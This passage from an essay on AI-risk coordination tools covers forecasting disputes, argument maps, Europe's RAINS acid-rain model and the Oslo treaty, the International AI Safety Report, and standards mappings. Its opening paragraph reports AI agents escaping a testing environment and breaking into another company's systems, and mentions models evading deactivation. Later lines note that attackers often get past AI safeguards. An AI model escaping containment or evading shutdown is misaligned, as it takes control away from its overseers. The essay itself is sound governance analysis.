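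The question about dangerous abilities should matter more. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face did part of what the question describes. For the answer to be yes, an evaluator would also have to conclude that models can acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. If the answer is yes, Yael's forecast implies that she and Blake will disagree more than before, at least until Blake sees the details.

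### False precision and early agreement

Exact probabilities can make a dispute look better understood than it is. The 2023 project asked participants what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe rose from 25% to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, it fell to 17%. One participant answered 90% and another 6%. A network that used either median would omit both the spread of answers and the difference between the two versions.

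People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly did not expect particular policies to affect their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. Unclear questions are another problem. One participant called a forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who would judge the answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one criterion would take a team of human engineers to meet and was much harder than the others.

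*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that single probabilities suit dice better than AI risk, where most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. It suggests reporting both Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, and Plausibility, the degree to which the evidence does not rule it out. If one side of a die has a star, two sides do not, and nobody has seen the other three, the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap shows how much is unknown. An argument map with such ranges would be harder to read, but readers would be less likely to mistake Ben's 3.5% for a measurement.

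Agreeing too soon is also a danger. In Zollman's model, researchers who share every result can all abandon the better option after some unlucky results. A shared map could have a similar effect if everyone stops looking for what it leaves out. Ana and Ben's network leaves out the theft of a well-tested model, so they could agree on every number and still miss that danger. In the 2022 tournament, a compromise between the superforecasters' 2035 and the experts' 2030 would have been less accurate than the experts' own forecast, because both forecasts were too late.

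As a precaution, people can draw their own maps and write down their estimates before they see anyone else's. A team can then compare the maps and keep the minority views on record. Software can reduce the work by producing several maps of the same subject for people to correct. It can also help opponents choose a test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to map the competing claims in a psychological dispute, and the collaboration led to two preregistered experiments. Using maps to design tests is better than using them to push people towards an average, although few disputes about long-term AI risk can be tested so directly.

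### Acting together without agreeing

Ana and Ben can support the same law without agreeing on the risk. Suppose both count a disaster as a loss of 100 units. The law reduces the chance of disaster by 11.2 percentage points on Ana's numbers and 1.2 on Ben's, so it is worth 11.2 units to her and 1.2 to him. If the law's downsides amount to 1 unit, both should support it. If they amount to 5, only Ana should. Their disagreement matters only if the downsides are between 1.2 and 11.2 units. The map is useful because Ana and Ben can find this range from it without settling who is right.

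Some of the 2023 participants reasoned similarly. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. One sceptic thought the policy response to a 1% chance and a 25% chance should be the same, since both were "too damn high". That seems right for precautions that take little effort, such as incident reporting, but less convincing for a long halt to AI development, because someone who thinks the danger is small may reasonably refuse to give up the benefits.

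Agreement on beliefs would not guarantee joint action either, as the climate experiments showed. The trials so far have measured only how well software reads arguments and how far people change their beliefs, not what people manage to do together. To test coordination, researchers could randomly assign pairs of opponents to use an argument map, hold a structured debate or have an ordinary conversation. Each pair would then try to agree on a safety test or a rule, and independent reviewers would judge whether the result was specific enough to use. A few months later, the researchers could check whether the participants' organisations had acted on it.

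Boeree has tried a format that comes closer to this than the forecasting project did. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, two people with different views on regulating AI debated in the usual way, then made the best case for each other's position, criticised their own and looked for solutions they could both accept. Boeree calls the format experimental and asked viewers which speaker they found more compelling. To test coordination, it would be more useful to ask the speakers which proposals they would both now support, and compare their answers with lists each had written privately before the debate.

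## What shared models, reports and standards have achieved in use

The trials of argument maps and structured debate lasted weeks or months, but institutions have used some other shared analytical tools for decades. A tool can lead to four outcomes: institutions help to produce it or start using it; they come to mean the same thing by the same words; they change a decision because of it; and the danger shrinks. The first is the easiest to achieve, and none guarantees the next. A ministry can cite a report in its speeches without changing its plans, and a changed plan doesn't reduce the danger if nobody carries it out.

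### A model of acid rain

The longest record comes from outside AI. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories can drift hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain, which kills fish and damages forests, so European governments need each other's help to protect their own lakes. In 1985 many of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did this without an integrated model, one that combines the costs of cutting pollution with how it spreads and what effects it has.

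An equal cut for every country wastes money if some of the sulphur was falling where it did little harm. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1988 the governments decided to base new negotiations on critical loads. A critical load is the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage. The load is high where the soil comes from limestone, which neutralises acid, and low where the soil comes from granite.

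The governments needed a way to turn critical loads into national targets. They used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria had been developing since 1983. Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, explains how it works. The model divides Europe into about 700 squares, each 150 kilometres wide. If country $i$ emits $e_i$ tons of sulphur and a share $a_{ij}$ of it lands in square $j$, the total deposition in that square is

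$$d_j = \sum_i a_{ij} e_i + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is sulphur from other sources. Each country also has a cost curve, which ranks measures such as burning low-sulphur coal or cleaning the exhaust gases from the cheapest to the most expensive. The user sets a maximum deposition for every square, and the model finds the set of national emissions that meets all the limits at the lowest total cost.

Suppose countries A and B both pollute one sensitive area, where deposition has to fall by 10,000 tons. A tenth of A's emissions and half of B's land there. A can cut its emissions for €100 a ton, and B for €200. Preventing a ton of deposition therefore costs €1,000 in A and €400 in B. The cheapest plan is for B to cut 20,000 tons for €4 million. Equal cuts of about 16,700 tons each would cost €5 million, but B would pay only €3.3 million of that, so it has a reason to prefer the more expensive plan.

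### From scenarios to a treaty

Negotiators had originally intended to follow the 1985 agreement with a 60% cut for every country, according to Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. Selin (2013), in *Case Study*, a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the model's results:

| Scenario | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost (billions of German marks) | Ecosystem area protected |
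|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Equal 60% cuts | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Targeted cuts (60% gap closure) | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| The treaty as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |

("Gap closure" means reducing the amount by which deposition exceeds the critical loads.)

The targeted cuts would have reduced total emissions by about as much as the equal cuts, but they would have cost 8 billion marks a year less and protected more land. In 1994 governments signed the Oslo Protocol, a treaty that Hordijk and Amann describe as the targeted scenario with "minor alterations". The alterations look larger than that in the table, where the treaty leaves 10% of the area unprotected instead of 7% and costs 3 billion marks more. Bargaining evidently moved governments some way from the cheapest plan, but the treaty was still cheaper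 and more protective than equal cuts.

The national pledges were very unequal. Patt points out in *Transboundary Air Pollution* that Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87% and Greece by 4%. Førsund writes that no earlier international agreement had divided cuts in a pollutant so unevenly.

The negotiators signed something different from what they had planned before they saw the scenarios, which is good evidence that the scenarios changed their decision. Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so they have a reason to credit it, but Førsund, an economist at the University of Oslo, also calls it the best example so far of an environmental economics model in real use.

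However, governments had already chosen critical loads as the basis for negotiation and were considering deep cuts before they asked for the scenarios, so the model did not create the political will to act. Patt (1998), in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, argues that critical loads involved many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as the cost-benefit analysis they replaced. Policymakers wanted to act quickly and overlooked this, so for a time critical loads seemed more reliable and less dependent on anyone's values. RAINS seems to have mattered most in helping governments that already wanted an agreement decide who would cut how much.

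### Whether the treaty reduced pollution

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% since their peak, but much of the fall had other causes. Wettestad (1996) studied four countries in *Acid Lessons?* and found that international agreements explained little of their cuts up to that time. Britain had a recession and used less energy, the Netherlands switched to its own natural gas, and Norway burned less heavy oil. Germany did impose strict environmental rules, but mainly because its public was alarmed about dying forests. In Eastern Europe, according to Grennfelt and colleagues, emissions did not fall substantially until industry collapsed around 1990.

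Wettestad wrote too early to judge the effects of the 1994 treaty. In *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, Finus and Tjotta (2003) compared the treaty's targets with what each country would have done in its own interest without it. They concluded that the targets were not a large advance, but that governments could not have agreed on more ambitious ones because each had too strong an incentive to leave the emission cuts to others.

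Other economists have compared emissions in countries that joined the treaty with those in countries that did not. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, a working paper by Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), estimated that the treaty reduced emissions by about 4% a year, which would leave them a third lower after ten years. But the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), allowed each country's emissions to follow their own curved trend and found no significant effect. Allowing for these trends is sensible, since a country whose emissions are already falling faster each year may be more willing to sign. But it can also hide a real effect that builds up gradually, and the data ended in 2002, eight years before the treaty's last deadline. The treaty may therefore have had some effect, but nobody can be confident of its size.

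Studies of total emissions also don't measure how well land was protected, which was the main purpose of using RAINS. In the scenarios, equal cuts would have reduced emissions more than the treaty did but protected less land. A better test would compare damage to lakes and forests under the treaty with the estimated damage under equal cuts.

### Relevance, credibility and fairness

Researchers who study global environmental assessments have found that an assessment's influence depends on whether decision-makers find it relevant to their choices, trust the science, and think the process treated them fairly. An accurate report can still be irrelevant if it arrives after the decision, or seem unfair if only a rival's scientists wrote it.

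RAINS did well on relevance, credibility and fairness. It was relevant because negotiators could ask what a proposal would cost and usually get an answer within minutes. Selin lists several reasons why negotiators found it credible, including the comparison of RAINS with two other models and trust in the institutions that did the modelling. On fairness, the countries supplied their own data, and IIASA had funding from both sides of the Iron Curtain.

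Countries that supply their own data can exaggerate their costs to get a smaller target. If B in the example above claimed that its cuts cost €600 a ton, preventing a ton of deposition through those cuts would seem to cost €1,200, and the model would assign all the cuts to A. A would then have to cut 100,000 tons for €10 million, although B could have prevented the same amount of deposition for €4 million. IIASA checked the data in detailed review sessions with each country and published it online, which makes exaggeration harder.

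Trust also has to be maintained. *European air pollution assessments* examines whether the scientific work behind the convention can stay credible and legitimate now that the EU makes air pollution policy too.

Selin asks students whether RAINS succeeded more because of the process than because of the model. The two are hard to separate. Førsund notes that information about national costs and environmental effects was scarce before the negotiations, and that countries probably came to understand their own costs fully only by taking part. A better model built by an outsider alone might have had less influence, because governments would have learned less from it and had more reason to doubt it.

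### Group model building

RAINS is only one success, and people may remember it because it was unusual. Group model building offers many more cases, on a smaller scale. A facilitator helps people build a model of a problem they share, including the feedback that makes it hard to solve. For example, hospital managers might realise that shorter waiting times attract more patients, which makes the waits longer again.

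Rouwette and colleagues' *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) covers 107 cases, so organisations have adopted the method. Its effect on their decisions is harder to judge, because most of the cases followed a single group over time and can't show what that group would have decided without the model. Evaluators also measured success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

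Controlled comparisons can solve part of this problem. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* describes one that compared the perceptions of 13 groups that used the method with those of 13 that did not. But participants may feel that a process went well even if it did not improve their decision. The number of groups is also small. If the method doubled the share of groups that changed a decision from 30% to 60%, a standard test with 13 groups on each side would miss the effect nearly two thirds of the time.

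In *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2015) recommend that researchers study multiple cases in applied settings and add more objective measures to their surveys. This advice would also suit trials of tools for AI risk, where researchers have mostly measured what participants believe.

### Joint tests of AI models

An AI equivalent of RAINS would be hard to build. European governments could measure sulphur in the air and rain at about 100 monitoring stations in 33 countries, and they had agreed on critical loads as a measure of how much pollution nature could tolerate. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI risk, and estimates such as the added cost of cybercrime depend heavily on guesses. The shared tools now in use for AI are designed for more modest purposes.

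Chatham House reports that the international network of government AI institutes already collaborates on benchmarks, evaluations and joint tests, which shows that these shared tools are in use. It proposes giving the institutes a formal role in responding to AI crises and expanding the network to host international teams of experts for emergencies. These proposals suggest ways to use the institutes' expertise but give no examples of decisions that joint tests have changed.

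Joint tests could also give governments a common vocabulary, if a score from one institute means the same as a score from another. For that, the institutes need to know why their results differ. Even identical tests can produce different results by chance. Suppose two institutes each give a model ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. There is a 19% chance that one institute sees at least one success while the other sees none. One government might then conclude that the model is dangerous and the other that it is not. With 30 attempts each, the chance of this falls to about 0.25%.

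If a difference remains after many attempts, the method is probably the cause. One institute may have given the model better tools or more time. Each institute can rerun the test with the other's settings, changing one at a time, to find out which matters. They could then agree on that setting, or at least report it with every score.

It would be harder to show that a joint test changed a decision. The UK institute's findings supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, but this was one institute's work, and it mostly confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made, since the company had restricted its own use of the model months earlier. A clearer case would be a company delaying a scheduled release because several institutes had found the same weakness.

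### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* tries to give governments a common account of the evidence on general-purpose AI. A panel representing 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advised on its *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). This is broad adoption, but the panel gives only technical feedback, and the governments do not have to accept the contents. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

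Neutrality probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to take part and to regard the process as fair, but it also makes the report less relevant when they have to choose a policy. A minister can learn from the update that sophisticated attackers get past AI safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, but not which of two proposed laws would protect more people or what each would cost. Negotiators could use RAINS to make that kind of comparison.

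The report may help to spread a common vocabulary, but the terms are not settled yet. The update uses "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" for companies' safety policies, and a footnote lists "Frontier AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks" as other names for them. The different names are a small problem if everyone knows they refer to the same thing.

The update reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. But the companies acted on their own tests, so this is not evidence that the report influenced them.

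Researchers could trace that influence by comparing policy drafts from before and after the report and asking officials why they made the changes. For instance, if a draft law covered only the release of a model, and officials added rules on monitoring after reading about safeguards that fail in use, the report would probably deserve some of the credit. A citation in a speech or law is weak evidence, because officials often look for a respected source after they have made up their minds.

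The report's scope is also open to criticism. Its focus on general-purpose AI leaves out many narrower systems, such as a program built only to rank job applicants, which can matter a great deal to the AI ethics community. The update also defers discussion of society's ability to withstand and recover from harm until the 2026 edition, a subject close to the one Mengesha thinks company policies neglect. These limits are reasonable for a report that has to stay readable and up to date, but they mean governments can't treat it as a complete account of AI risk.

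### Tables that link standards

Companies often have to follow several standards with similar requirements. A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that matches parts of one standard to parts of another. For example, such tables link the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Tanner and colleagues' proposal to connect AI rules through anchors and hooks would also rely on such comparisons.

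A mapping between two standards is mainly meant to save work. Suppose a company already meets one standard and now has to document 100 requirements of another, at 10 hours each. If a table shows that 60 of them match work it has already done, and checking each match takes 2 hours, the total falls from 1,000 hours to 520. If half of the matches turn out to be partial and take 6 hours each instead of 2, the total is 640. That still saves 360 hours, but a bad match could lead the company to skip something important.

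Most of the evidence so far is about building shared models, reports and standards rather than using them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked vocabularies, based on the EU's AI Act and ISO standards, that let software record an AI system's purpose and risks in a consistent form. The work covered seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, which shows how much maintenance a shared vocabulary can need while the law is changing. The EU's own technical standards for the Act were past their deadline and still incomplete when the paper was written.

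A community group that maintains a larger vocabulary for data protection has agreed to include both of these vocabularies. This is evidence of adoption, and it makes common terms available to anyone who wants them. But it doesn't show that two companies would describe the same risk in the same way, which is also unknown for the AI Risk Repository, or that anyone saved time or chose a better safeguard. The vocabularies cover AI systems rather than general-purpose models, so they would be of limited use to the companies with frontier safety frameworks.

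A mapping could even make decisions worse if companies treat matching words as equal protection. Two standards may both require "regular testing", but one may mean monthly tests and the other yearly ones. A good mapping would note the difference, so that a company that meets the looser standard knows it has to do more to meet the stricter one.

### A trial of changed decisions

Researchers could use the delay in the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to test whether a mapping changes decisions. Many companies that make hiring tools will have to decide on safeguards before the rules apply on 2 December 2027. Researchers could recruit 80 of these companies and ask each to write down, in confidence, which safeguards it plans to use and why.

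A random half would then receive a table linking the standards they already follow to the Act's requirements. The others would receive the same standards and legal texts, but would get the table only after the trial. Both groups would have the same number of hours with an adviser, so that extra advice could not explain any difference between them.

Six months later, reviewers who didn't know which companies had the table would compare each company's safeguards with its original plan. If 30% of the companies without the table and 60% of those with it had made a substantial change, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies would also log their hours to show whether the table saved work.

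With little extra work, the researchers could check whether the companies share a vocabulary by giving them all the same description of a faulty hiring tool and asking each company which risks it would record. If the table works as a shared language, the companies that have it should agree more often than those that don't.

To find out whether the changed safeguards are better, the reviewers could run each company's tool on the same set of invented job applications, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex or age, and count the unfair rejections. Fewer unfair rejections among the companies with the table would be early evidence that the table also reduced the risk to applicants.

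The same design would not work for government AI institutes, because there are too few of them to form two large groups. Researchers could instead randomise when the institutes see each other's results. For a randomly chosen half of the hazards in a joint exercise, the institutes would see the results before advising their governments, and for the other half only afterwards. If their advice differed between the two halves, and governments acted on it, the exchange of results would have changed decisions.
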